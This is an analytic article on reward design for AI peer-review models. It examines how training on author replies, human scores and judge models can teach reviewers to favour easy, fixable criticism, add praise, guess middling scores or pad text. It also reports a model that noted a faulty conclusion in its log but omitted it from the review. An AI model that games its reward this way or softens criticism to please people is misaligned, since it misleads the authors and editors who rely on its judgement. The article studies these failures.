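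So preference training did roughly what its designers wanted, and the comments didn't become less grounded. However, the raters weren't asked whether a comment identified the paper's most serious problem. The closest rating, which DPO barely changed (4.70 to 4.76), was for relevance to the requested topic and the paper's main contributions, and a comment can be relevant to those contributions without casting doubt on them.

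### Fixable criticism and important criticism

Authors resist criticism on some topics much more than on others. They defended their paper without changing it in response to 53.5% of the points about theory and 53.3% of those about novelty, but only 16.4% of those about presentation. If a developer rewarded a model for every point that authors accept, the model could learn to write about figures and avoid proofs.

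RbtAct's design largely prevents this. The two points in a pair always share a topic, and the SFT data contain equally many examples of each topic. The user also chooses the topic, so a model asked to comment on theory can't switch to the font size in a figure.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues examine whether their data overemphasise minor issues, counting writing and presentation as minor and the other five topics as major. Authors defended themselves against 45.4% of the major points and 20.9% of the minor ones. But they had made or specifically planned a revision for 50.7% of the major points, so the data contain plenty of accepted criticism on major topics.

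This is a weak test of severity, because it treats every point about experiments as major. A request for results on one more dataset counts the same as evidence that the main experiment is invalid. Comparing topics can't show which of these the model learns to prefer, because both are about experiments.

In the appendix, Wu and colleagues also split 105 papers into three equal groups by average human score. A judge model rated RbtAct's comments as more actionable than a baseline system's in every group, by 0.27 points for the weakest papers and 0.19 for the strongest. The researchers think weaker papers may benefit more because the training helps the model prioritise fixable issues. That helps an author who wants to improve a paper, but an area chair deciding whether to accept it may care more about a problem the author can't fix.

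*AppliedScientist* (2026) gives some idea of how much fixable criticism can differ from important criticism. It describes an AI system that revises papers in response to AI reviews. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea, such as a lack of novelty. In a separate sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, a language model attributed 35% of the rejections to the idea and another 17% to both the idea and its execution. Eighteen cases aren't many, and an AI reviewer judged whether each weakness had been resolved. Still, if these numbers are roughly right, about half of rejections are at least partly due to weaknesses that revision rarely fixes.

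### How GoodPoint defines success

*GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used author replies from about 19,000 ICLR papers submitted between 2020 and 2026. GPT-4.1 recorded whether the authors agreed with each review point and what they said they would do about it. A point succeeds if the authors agree with it and either promise a revision or defer the matter to future work, so a polite deferral counts as much as a new experiment.

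The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, another model with about eight billion parameters, only on successful points. The SFT examples contain no criticism that authors rejected, so selection by authors starts before preference training. Wu and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for RbtAct's SFT stage.

Mun and colleagues used two kinds of preference pairs for DPO. Some compared real sets of review points, where authors had accepted at least two more points in the preferred set than in the rejected one. For the others, GPT-5 mini rewrote a successful point to make it either generic, vague, inaccurate, non-essential or unsupportive, and the reviewing model learned to prefer the original.

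Training a reviewer to be supportive carries a fairly small risk of flattery here, because the unsupportive version in each pair is supposed to make the same criticism in blunter or more dismissive words. A judge model gave these rewrites 2.88 out of 3 for preserving everything except the tone. The two versions therefore differ mostly in kindness rather than substance, whereas ordinary preference data often mix the two.

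The rewriting instructions treat hedged language as part of a supportive tone. "This comparison may be unfair" is kinder than "this comparison is unfair", but it is also a weaker claim. A model trained to prefer the hedged version might still describe a fatal flaw as a possible concern, and Mun and colleagues didn't test for this.

The pairs with inaccurate and non-essential points should have the opposite effect, teaching the model to avoid false and trivial criticism. But the instructions for creating a non-essential point describe it as replacing core *fixable* issues, so even these pairs teach the model little about flaws that authors can't repair.

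### A citation and a confound

Suppose a paper presents a new way to train translation models and reports better translations than a baseline. One reviewer points out that the paper doesn't cite a closely related study. Another notices that the new model was trained on twice as much data as the baseline. This is a confound, a second difference between the models that could explain the result. If the extra data explain the whole improvement, the paper has no main result.

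The authors add the citation the same afternoon. They respond to the comment about the confound by saying that using more data is normal in their field and that the comparison stands.

GoodPoint counts the comment about the citation as a success and the comment about the confound as a failure. Its SFT examples can therefore include the citation comment but not the confound comment. In its DPO data, the citation comment can help a set of comments become the preferred one, while the confound comment counts against any set that includes it.

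RbtAct would never pair the missing related work with the confound, because the first falls under novelty and the second under experiments. Suppose another reviewer asks for results on a third language, which the authors can produce overnight. This request is also about experiments, so RbtAct could pair it with the confound. If the authors add the third language but only defend themselves against the confound, the request for a third language is marked as the preferred comment. Pairs of a revision and a plain defence are the most common type in RbtAct's data, at 45.3%.

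The label is the same whether the authors are dodging a fair criticism or correcting a mistaken one. If the two models had in fact been trained on equal amounts of data, and the reviewer had missed this on page six of the paper, the authors would still defend themselves and the pair would still have the same winner. But the pair would then teach the model not to make false accusations, which is useful.

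What the model learns overall therefore depends heavily on how often the criticism authors dispute is right. Neither project measured this. An expert could answer much of this question by checking a few hundred disputed points against the papers, though the work would be slow.

Even a modest preference for easy requests could matter. Suppose they are preferred to threatening criticism in 60% of the pairs that compare the two, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a model started with even odds, the formula in the previous section implies that the optimal model at $\beta = 0.1$, the value GoodPoint uses, would favour the easy request by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Actual training probably stays far from this optimum. Mun and colleagues stopped DPO after 50 steps to prevent overfitting, and their pairs compare sets of points instead of single ones.

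### GoodPoint before and after DPO

Mun and colleagues evaluated their models on two automatic measures. For the first, they trained a separate model to predict whether authors would agree with a point and act on it. Before running this model, they removed points that a judge model scored below typical human feedback for accuracy, tone, prioritisation or grounding in the paper.

The other measure compares a model's points with a "consensus" list of points that at least two human reviewers raised and the authors accepted. Precision is the share of the model's points that match something on this list, and recall is the share of the list that the model finds.

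| Model | Predicted author success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 8.0% | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| GoodPoint after SFT | 9.2% | 0.138 | 0.112 |
| GoodPoint after DPO | 14.7% | 0.093 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 45.8% | 0.130 | 0.165 |

DPO increased predicted success by 60% and reduced precision by a third, as one would expect if the model had learned to please authors. Its comments became more acceptable to the simulated authors, but fewer of them matched problems that several reviewers had noticed independently.

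But there are other plausible explanations:

- The data had different formats. In the SFT stage, the model learned from one reviewer's points at a time. For DPO, the researchers merged the points of all the reviewers of a paper, which could encourage broader feedback with more points that only one reviewer would make.
- The judge model's filter scores several of the same qualities that the spoiled pairs train. Predicted success could have risen because the comments became more specific, even if they were no easier to accept.
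- SFT imitates human reviewers, so a high match with human reviewers is unsurprising. A correct point that no reviewer raised counts as a miss. Mun and colleagues favour this sort of explanation and suggest that DPO helps the model find useful points beyond those that reviewers usually raise.

The results also vary by year. On papers from 2020 to 2025, precision after DPO was slightly below that of the original Qwen model. On papers from 2026, it was 0.11, well above the original model's 0.06 but below the 0.15 reached after SFT. A preference for easy criticism alone doesn't obviously explain why the results depend so much on the year.

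The prediction of author success is also shaky. In a test on 1,000 human review points, authors had agreed with 864. The predictor was right about agreement 71.7% of the time, while always guessing "agree" would have been right 86.4% of the time. However, a constant guess would be useless for comparing models, and the researchers had trained the predictor on a balanced mix of accepted and rejected points. They suspect that the predictor sometimes accepts generic comments, which is one reason for the filter.

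A bigger problem is that neither measure gives credit for criticism that authors dispute, which is the criticism that matters most for this question. Even if three reviewers had raised the confound in the translation paper, it would not be on the consensus list if the authors had disputed it, and a perfect predictor of authors' replies would count it as a failure. A model could avoid all disputed criticism without lowering its score on either measure.

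The topics of the points predicted to succeed give mixed evidence of a shift towards easy criticism. Compared with the original Qwen model, predicted-successful criticism of novelty almost disappeared after DPO, and points about missing citations became nearly eight times as common among those that matched nothing on the consensus list. But missing citations had been even more common after SFT, so DPO reduced them. Points about theoretical soundness, which authors often dispute in RbtAct's data, became somewhat more common than in the original model. These figures include only points that the predictor expects authors to accept, and a few comments can change the rates for rare topics a lot.

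### Thirteen authors judge feedback on their own papers

Mun and colleagues also asked 13 authors, mostly PhD students, to judge AI feedback on their own papers. For each paper, the authors saw about five points from each of three models, in random order.

| | Qwen3-8B | GoodPoint after DPO | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors agreed with the point | 41.5% | 58.1% | 72.3% |
| Authors would revise or defer to future work | 32.3% | 40.3% | 56.9% |
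| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.77 | 3.40 |

GoodPoint's comments were significantly more specific and helpful than those of the original Qwen model. The differences in agreement and action were not statistically significant, with only about 60 points per model. The study also left out the SFT model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from preference training.

The authors had less reason for author-outcome bias here than in an actual review, because the feedback didn't recommend acceptance or rejection. But the study, like OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, measured success by much the same kind of approval used in training, so a model could have appeared to improve by learning to avoid unwelcome criticism.

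Gemini 3 Flash did best even though it wasn't trained on GoodPoint's author replies. This suggests that authors' agreement depends a lot on the model's competence. A stronger model probably misreads papers less often, and authors notice. That gives some reason to hope that authors' replies reward accuracy at least as much as agreeableness.

### How much authors' replies can be trusted

Authors' replies are plentiful and inexpensive training data. One year of one conference provided all of RbtAct's pairs, and the developers didn't have to pay experts to compare reviews. Authors can also spot criticism that misreads their paper, and AI reviewers need this correction more than human reviewers do. In GoodPoint's study, authors dismissed 4.6% to 24.2% of AI reviewers' points, depending on the model, because the paper already covered them, compared with 1.3% of human reviewers' points.

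At ICLR, authors also have reason not to deny every criticism, because the discussion is public and the reviewer can still change the score. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers were less likely to raise their scores after a generic or vague defence, and more likely to do so after a clarification backed by evidence.

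The same pressure encourages authors to make small concessions. Of the ICLR 2024 papers whose average score rose during the discussion, 57.6% were accepted, compared with 12.4% of those whose score stayed the same. This is only a correlation, and the papers whose scores rose had started out higher. But authors could reasonably conclude that keeping reviewers happy is worth some effort. Agreeing to run an easy extra experiment may earn goodwill, so it is much weaker evidence that the reviewer's criticism was good than admitting to a damaging flaw.

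Authors don't always make the changes they promise reviewers. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) used language models to extract 84,739 commitments from replies at ICLR 2025 and look for them in the final papers. About 24% were missing, most often experiments or comparisons. The count is approximate, because people checking such cases also disagreed fairly often. A missing change doesn't prove bad faith, since an experiment may have failed or the authors may have run out of time. Still, Chen and Gurevych describe authors who feel compelled to promise more for a better score, even when the additions have little to do with the paper's main claims.

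Both teams acknowledge this problem. Wu and colleagues write that replies reflect what authors do in the short term and can include strategic promises. Mun and colleagues mention time constraints, community norms and the incentives of the rebuttal. RbtAct partly addresses the problem by ranking completed revisions above promises, although in 31% of its pairs the preferred point had led only to a promise. GoodPoint's definition of success doesn't distinguish completed revisions from promised ones.

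Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) object in *PaperCritic* that authors' replies are noisy labels of review quality. Wu and colleagues hope that a large dataset provides enough signal despite the noise, which is reasonable if authors accept bad points and reject good ones more or less at random. But if authors systematically resist criticism that threatens their main claim, a model trained on more data will learn more reliably to avoid such criticism.

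Missing replies could add to the bias. Authors took part in the discussion of only about 80% of the reviews at ICLR 2024, and RbtAct drops points without a matching reply. Authors who receive very negative reviews may see no point in answering and withdraw their papers instead. The dataset would then contain too little of the damaging criticism that led authors to withdraw.

### Learning how to fix a problem

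A developer can also use authors' replies to find out how a problem might be fixed, without treating the replies as verdicts. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much the same group as RbtAct, takes this approach. GPT-5.4 reads a review point together with the authors' reply and rewrites the point as a diagnosis and a plan for revision. An eight-billion-parameter model then learns to produce both, through SFT followed by GRPO. A judge model provides most of the reward, using a list of criteria written for each weakness.

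In the translation example, the model could learn from the reply how to add a third language without also learning that asking for one was better than complaining about the confound. The user again chooses which type of weakness the model should look for, so the model has less freedom to avoid awkward subjects.

The benchmark for ActReview is still selective, because it includes only criticism that led to a concrete revision. By design, it leaves out deep conceptual disagreements and flaws that can't be fixed, so high scores on it are not evidence that the model can find a fatal flaw.

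Human raters compared the model's output with GPT-5.1's on 200 cases. They found its suggestions more actionable 56.3% of the time, counting ties as half, but rated its diagnoses about equal in technical accuracy, at 49.6%. The model does more than repeat the fixes authors were willing to make. In 50 difficult cases where the authors' fix was incomplete, it extended or rejected that fix 66% of the time.

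## What do models learn when they are rewarded for agreeing with human reviewers or a judge model?

Human reviewers and judge models have less reason than authors to reward a kind review, because the paper isn't theirs. Training a model to agree with human reviewers can make it much less lenient. One model's average score fell from 8.1 out of 10 to 5.4, the same as the human average, after it learned from human reviews. But agreement is hard to turn into a reward, because a model can earn a high reward by giving safe, middling scores, writing at length or repeating a paper's claims about itself. Most papers about these models don't report whether training made the reviews kinder or harsher.

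### Imitating human reviewers

OpenReviewer is the model that went from 8.1 to 5.4. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2025) collected 141,000 reviews of NeurIPS and ICLR papers, filtered them by length and reviewer confidence, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining 79,000. They then used the same prompt to have OpenReviewer and four general-purpose models from 2024 review 400 held-out papers.

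| Reviewer | Average score (1 to 10) | Average distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 | 3.03 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 0.96 |
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | |

The row for Llama 3.1 8B matters most because OpenReviewer was trained from that model. The comparison isolates one training step, which removed the leniency, at least on average. However, that step was SFT, not preference training, and the comparison can't show why Llama was lenient. Its preference training may have caused the leniency, or it may not have learned what scores these conferences give. The general-purpose models in the table are now about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

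An average of 5.4 doesn't prove good judgement either, since much of what OpenReviewer learned may be that most papers get a 5 or a 6. Such a model would probably still give 5s and 6s at a workshop where most papers are weak. Idahl and Ahmadi don't report how many weaknesses each model listed, but they did ask GPT-4o which of two reviews was closer to the human reviews of the same paper. It chose OpenReviewer's between 60% and 76% of the time, depending on which model OpenReviewer was compared with.

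Later experiments use two other systems from the same period, CycleReviewer and DeepReview, as comparisons. According to Wu and colleagues, CycleReviewer was trained to mimic human scores so that it could grade papers written by a second model, and DeepReview splits a review into checking novelty, assessing the paper and verifying its own reliability.

### Rewarding kinds of sentences

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, wanted to fix AI reviews that are shallow and praise too much. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on human reviews and then trained it further with GRPO. To compute the reward, a classifier checks each sentence of a review for eight aspects: criticism, praise, examples, importance and relevance, materials and methods, presentation, results, and suggestions. The reward is

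$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k\, a_k(y) + w_9\, M(x,y),$$

where $a_k(y)$ is the share of sentences in review $y$ that show aspect $k$. $M(x,y)$ is METEOR, a measure of how much wording the review shares with the paper $x$.

The researchers trained two models that differ only in their reward weights. For REMOR-U, every weight is 1, so a sentence of praise earns the same reward as a sentence of criticism. For REMOR-H, they used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to fit the weights to people's votes on which of two reviews was better. Shared wording got a weight of 8.67, suggestions got 0.16, and "importance and relevance" got 0.11. The other six aspects, including criticism and praise, got the minimum of 0.01.

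Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that people don't favour criticism. Their evidence is weak, because they tested the fit on only 130 votes and it predicted them only moderately well. They also ruled out negative weights. A standard fit that allowed them gave criticism a weight of −0.20 and praise −0.11, so these voters didn't favour praise either. The weight on shared wording is huge partly because METEOR, which measures it, has such small values, averaging only 0.026 for human reviews.

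The table shows the average rewards on about 5,500 ICLR papers, along with the shares of critical and praising sentences.

| Reviewer | Uniform reward | Human-aligned reward | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.654 | 0.285 | 0.212 | 0.129 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.445 | 0.384 | 0.058 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, before this training | 1.317 | 0.283 | 0.026 | 0.116 |
| After SFT | 2.349 | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.263 |
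| REMOR-U | 3.884 | 0.470 | 0.310 | 0.605 |
| REMOR-H | 2.614 | 0.670 | 0.169 | 0.333 |

Each REMOR model scores more than twice as high as human reviewers on the reward it was trained to raise, so this result mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The researchers acknowledge that experts would still have to compare the reviews blind.

The last two columns are more informative about flattery. Between SFT and REMOR-U, the share of critical sentences rose by 0.08 and the share of praising ones by 0.34. The reward weights both equally, but training added about four times as much praise as criticism, perhaps because praise is easier to add. Human reviewers of these papers criticised more than they praised, while REMOR-U praised almost twice as much as it criticised. This contrast depends on the papers, though. Human reviewers of a second set, from ACL 2017 and NeurIPS 2019, also praised more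 than they criticised, by 0.244 to 0.161.

REMOR-H's reward hardly depends on praise or criticism, yet praise rose and criticism fell during reinforcement learning. This may be because papers describe their own work favourably, so a review that reuses a paper's wording picks up some of its optimism. Taechoyotin and Acuna found REMOR-H's reviews too long, redundant and hard to understand, and they blame the reward for shared wording. Copying a paper's abstract into the review, one of the tricks in the padding experiment, would also raise the METEOR score.

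This is one of the few experiments that measure praise before and after a single training step. But Taechoyotin and Acuna don't report scores for the papers, so we can't tell whether the extra praise came with a more favorable verdict.

### Criticism for its own sake

Giving criticism a larger weight, the obvious remedy, would also reward invented complaints, because the classifier only recognises what criticism looks like and doesn't check whether it is true. If 4 of a review's 20 sentences are critical, its criticism score is 0.20. If the model adds five invented complaints, 9 of 25 sentences are critical and the score rises to 0.36.

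The added complaints would lower the shares of the other aspects unless the same sentences counted towards those aspects too. So the reward favors sentences that cover several aspects at once. "The results are promising, but the authors should explain them better" could count as praise, criticism, a comment on the results and a suggestion. REMOR-U appears to have learned to write something like this. The eight shares for its reviews add up to an average of 3.85 aspects per sentence, compared with 1.6 in human reviews. If every complaint comes with a compliment, the criticism score can rise while the review becomes gentler.

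In one example, a human reviewer of a paper on predicting how fluids move objected that an existing type of network did about as well as the new method, and better in one figure. The reviewer also objected that the authors hadn't tested new starting conditions. REMOR-U's review asked for more concise sections and better organised tables, and called the paper a valuable contribution. Taechoyotin and Acuna chose this example because the human review earned much more reward, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a review can contain many critical sentences without casting doubt on the main result.

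### Agreeing with supplied context

Their next system gives the model more to work with. In *REM-CTX* (2026), Taechoyotin and Acuna supply descriptions of the paper's figures and an assessment of its novelty, both written by other language models. They keep REMOR's nine measures at equal weight and add two rewards for agreeing with this context:

$$R = R_{\text{quality}} + C_{\text{fig}} + C_{\text{nov}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

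$R_{\text{quality}}$ is the sum of the nine measures. $C_{\text{fig}}$ is the share of sentences about figures that agree with the supplied description, or zero if there are no such sentences. $C_{\text{nov}}$ is the equivalent measure for novelty, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the model for writing out its reasoning before the review.

Criticism was the only aspect that declined during training, even though it had the same weight as the others. It tended to fall as praise and agreement about novelty rose. The researchers standardised the training curves, so these show the direction of each change but not its size.

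The reward for agreement could well have this effect. If the supplied assessment calls a paper novel, the model loses reward for disputing that, even when the model is right. Any generosity in the assessment would then carry over into the review. But the paper's own comparison gives this explanation little support, because a version with neither context reward agreed with the novelty assessments slightly more often than the full model (0.58 against 0.56). The base model and the papers also differ from REMOR's, and either difference could explain why criticism rose in REMOR-U but fell here.

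REM-CTX's evaluation, like REMOR's, measures aspects of the text, not scores. A falling share of criticism is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure leniency without a comparison with the severity of human reviews.

### Closeness to the human score

A more direct way to discourage leniency is to reward a model for giving the score that human reviewers gave. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, combine this with a judge model's opinion of the text. Half of the reward follows fixed rules and half comes from the judge:

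$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\alpha\, e^{-(s-\hat{s})^2/2\sigma^2} + \beta R_f,\; 0,\; 1\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{judge}}.$$

Here $s$ is the average human score and $\hat{s}$ is the model's. The exponential is 1 when the scores are equal and shrinks as they move apart, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly it shrinks. $R_f$ subtracts a point for each missing part of the review. The clip keeps the first half of the reward between 0 and 1. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the generated review to a reference review and 0 otherwise.

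They started from Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned it on reviews from the DeepReview dataset and then applied reinforcement learning. The test used 472 papers from ICLR 2025, chosen so that low, middling and high scores were about equally common. Rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of papers matches that of human reviewers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
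|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 12.02 | 0.16 |
| After SFT | 2.83 | 0.34 |
| ReviewRL, after reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 0.63 |
| CycleReviewer | 4.41 | 0.48 |
| DeepReview | 3.45 | 0.54 |

The untrained model's error of 12 means it missed the human score by about 3.5 points, even though the prompt told it to be strict. Zeng and colleagues note that such models typically overestimate papers. SFT accounts for most of the reduction in error, as one would expect from OpenReviewer. Reinforcement learning improved the ranking of the papers much more than it reduced the distance from human scores. The choice of algorithm made little difference. PPO, GRPO and the team's default method all had final errors between 2.59 and 2.69.

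The paper plots the distribution of scores but doesn't report the average. The final model's mean squared error of 2.59 doesn't show whether it tends to give scores that are too high or too low. It does mean that its scores are at most about 1.6 points too generous or too harsh on average, because the square of the average error can't exceed the average squared error. On a ten-point scale, that leaves room for noticeable leniency. The paper also doesn't count the weaknesses in each review.

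### Why guessing the mean is safe

When the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model gave most papers a score of around 6. Rewarding the model for scoring close to the target encourages this whenever it is unsure.

Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of paper apart. Human reviewers gave half of these papers an average score of 3 and the other half an average of 7. The model has to pick one score for all of them.

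| Model's score | Squared error on the weak papers | Squared error on the strong papers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The best choice is 5, although no paper in the group received a 5. This holds in general. If $s$ is the uncertain human score and $c$ the model's guess, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-c)^2\big] = \text{Var}(s) + \big(\mathbb{E}[s]-c\big)^2.$$

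The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the guess equals the mean. So the less information a model extracts from a paper, the closer its best guess is to the average of all papers.

A model can match the average human score while giving weak papers two points too many and strong papers two too few. Such a model is lenient towards weak papers, where leniency does the most harm.

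OpenReviewer's scores differed from the human scores by 0.96 points on average. A reviewer who gave every paper 5.4 without reading it would do about as well, if the papers' average scores follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 1.2 found in the test. OpenReviewer had still learned something about which papers reviewers like. Its scores varied almost as much as the human ones, and scores with that much variation but no relation to the papers would have been off by about 1.3 points.

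The reward in ReviewRL differs from the squared error in a way that can change which score earns the most. In the example above, with $\sigma = 3$, a score of 5 earns 0.80 on average, while a 3 or a 7 earns 0.71. With $\sigma = 1$, a 5 earns only 0.14 and a 3 or a 7 earns 0.50, so the model earns more by choosing 3 or 7, even though it will be badly wrong half the time. A small $\sigma$ can thus discourage middle scores when papers fall into two distinct groups, but real scores rarely split this way. Zeng and colleagues found that a large share of human averages lie between 5 and 6, so the middle is a safe guess whatever the value of $\sigma$.

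To counter this, they removed some papers with middling scores from the training data and repeated some with extreme scores. That helped, but it wasn't enough without SFT. The rank correlation of 0.63 is the best sign that the final model doesn't just guess the mean, because a constant score can't rank papers. Bunched scores alone wouldn't show that a reward for closeness caused the bunching, since models without reviewing training also tend to use a narrow part of the scale.

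The human scores may be misleading. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, left scores out of their training data because the available scores are usually from after the rebuttal, while the review text is from before it. If a reviewer raised a score from 4 to 6 after the authors replied, a model trained on the final score would learn to attach a 6 to criticism that originally justified a 4.

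### What a judge model adds

When Zeng and colleagues rewarded only the score and the format, the reviews became generic and scored no better than after supervised fine-tuning. A model can get the score right without explaining it, so the judge model is there to reward the explanation.

In ReviewRL the judge is Qwen2.5-14B, another general-purpose chatbot. Its instructions list six criteria: accuracy, coverage, detail, comparison with earlier work, constructiveness and clarity. Constructiveness includes a professional and constructive tone. The judge must pick a winner, so when two reviews are equally good, even a slight bias toward length or a pleasant tone decides the whole reward. The model's responses grew longer during the first 10 of the 15 training steps. The extra length may have added useful detail, or it may have resulted from the judge's bias toward longer reviews.

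A different judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then scored the trained model above the SFT model on all seven qualities it graded. The largest gains were in avoiding made-up claims, from 4.15 to 4.62 out of 5, and in the correctness of claims, from 4.18 to 4.52. This is encouraging, but the two judge models may share biases, and neither had a criterion for whether the review was severe enough. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether their judge tends to choose the more favourable of two reviews.

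The reward also doesn't depend on whether the text justifies the score. The score has to match the human average, and the judge model has to rate the text highly, so a review that pairs a low score with a gentle list of minor complaints can do well on both. An author would learn from such a review that the paper is weak but not why.

Su and colleagues object to judge models because their scores often change with the model and prompt, so training on them may teach style instead of accuracy. They reward reviews for being close in meaning to a human review and for citing sources that the model looked up. This removes the judge model's bias toward a pleasant tone, but the model being trained gets no reward for finding a serious flaw that the human reviewers missed.

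### Rewarding evidence

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, also try to reward detail, but require evidence for it. Their model reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of the authors' claims, its own open questions and its notes. Each strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in this log. In the last phase of training, the reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{valid}} + r_{\text{complete}} + 2\, r_{\text{quality}} + r_{\text{score}}, \qquad r_{\text{score}} = \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{|\hat{s}-\bar{s}|}{9}\right).$$

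The first term subtracts a point for an invalid action, such as citing an entry that doesn't exist. The second checks that the review has a summary, a score, at least one strength and at least one weakness. A judge model supplies the third term by grading technical depth and how well the comments refer to specific parts of the paper. The last term rewards a score close to $\bar{s}$, the average human score. To avoid the problem with rebuttals, Fang and colleagues matched each paper's original version with its initial scores.

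This score reward depends on the absolute error, so the best guess under uncertainty is the median, not the mean. In the example with scores of 3 and 7, any guess from 3 to 7 earns the same reward. When most papers receive similar scores, the median is also a safe, middling score.

On 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, the eight-billion-parameter ProReviewer had an average $r_{\text{score}}$ of 0.88, which corresponds to an error of about 1.1 points from the human average. If the papers' scores were as spread out as those in OpenReviewer's test, guessing the same score for every paper would reach about 0.89. Fang and colleagues don't report ProReviewer's average score or whether its errors were too high or too low, and they don't compare how many weaknesses it lists with how many human reviewers list. So we can't tell from this result whether the model is lenient.

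They also ran a test that doesn't depend on human scores. They used 115 papers in which Gurevych and another colleague, Nils Dycke, had earlier planted logical errors, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the results. Each paper had three faulty versions, each with one error. They counted an error as found if the review mentioned it among the weaknesses. All the models below were trained on the same data from the same eight-billion-parameter base, except AI-Scientist-v2, a system that relies on prompts and ran on a model with 397 billion parameters.

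| Model | Closeness to human scores | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | 0.85 | 5% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 (prompted) | 0.83 | 21% |
| ReviewRL, rebuilt by Fang and colleagues | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 0.88 | 27% |

CycleReviewer's and DeepReview's scores differed from the human average by only about 1.4 points, but the models almost never found the error. AI-Scientist-v2's scores were slightly further from human scores, but it found far more errors. The two columns come from different papers, but the gap is large enough to show that a model can learn to predict a paper's score without learning to find its errors. A developer who checked only the scores would have judged these models about equally good.

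ReviewRL and ProReviewer had the same reward functions in this experiment, so the reward can't explain the ten-point gap between them. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap to how ProReviewer gathers evidence.

The researchers examined 50 cases in which ProReviewer had failed to report a faulty conclusion. In 44% of them, the model had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the review in favour of other weaknesses. In one example, it recorded that the conclusion overstated the results, but the review mentioned only missing baselines and limited ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time). This looks like the preference for easy criticism that training on authors' replies might cause, although no author influenced this reward. A simpler explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on how serious a weakness is. A detailed remark about a missing baseline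 can score as highly for depth and specificity as one that overturns the paper's conclusion.

Five experienced human reviewers compared pairs of reviews and preferred ProReviewer's to every other system's for technical depth, references to specific parts of the paper, and clarity about what authors should do. They were told to ignore length, which removes one known bias, but they weren't asked which review identified the most important problem.

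Ryu and colleagues retrained one small model with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, a preference reward and a similarity reward in turn. They measured how well it found sound, important criticisms using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The best result from these four methods was 23.7. A model rewarded directly for finding such criticisms scored 45.1.

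## What changes when the reward is for correct criticism?

PaperCritic, the small model that scored 45.1 in the comparison just described, was trained with a reward for correct criticism. It found more of the known flaws in its test papers than models trained in the usual ways, and a larger share of its criticisms were good. The reward has to balance finding flaws against avoiding mistakes, because a model rewarded only for avoiding mistakes learns to leave most flaws out, and one rewarded only for finding flaws learns to invent them. Other language models made most of the judgments about which criticisms were correct.

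### Sound and substantive

To develop the criteria, Ryu and colleagues asked two research scientists and five PhD students to rate review points about papers in their own fields, then interviewed them about their ratings. After the team set aside remarks about novelty, clarity and interest, all seven experts shared two criteria. A review point is sound if its premises are true and the evidence supports its claim. It is substantive if it raises a critical concern about one of the paper's main claims.

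Language models then applied these criteria to a large number of review points:

1. A model lists the paper's three to six main claims and the evidence for each.
2. It discards points that don't bear on whether the claims hold, such as complaints about wording.
3. It picks the claim that the point most directly challenges.
4. It lists the facts that must be true for the criticism to work and checks them, mainly against the paper. The point scores 2 if they are all true, 1 if none is clearly false but at least one remains unsettled, and 0 if any is clearly false. Only a 2 counts as sound.
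5. It scores, from 0 to 3, how directly the point bears on the claim and how much damage it would do if true. A substantive point needs at least 2 on both scales.

Politeness makes no difference to the soundness score. A gently worded question that rests on a false premise still gets a 0, and so does a point that combines a valid concern with a false one.

In the earlier translation example, the complaint about the new model's extra training data is true and threatens the main result, so it is both sound and substantive, whatever the authors reply. The missing citation is eliminated at step 2. The request for a third language probably gets a 1 for damage, the level for gaps that the authors could likely fix with more support, so it isn't substantive. RbtAct's training data could rank that request above the complaint about the extra data, but these criteria rank the complaint higher. If the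 two models had used equal amounts of data, the complaint would score 0.

### How many review points are good?

The resulting dataset, PaperSound-23K, contains 23,215 review points about 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. People wrote some and language models wrote the rest. Only 55.0% of the points were sound, 25.9% contained a clearly false premise, and the labelling model couldn't settle the remaining 19.1%.

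Most of the sound points were about something important, but only 49.2% of them would at least moderately weaken a main claim. So at most 27% of all the points were both sound and substantive. A model trained to imitate unfiltered reviews mostly learns to write points that are unsound, not substantive, or both.

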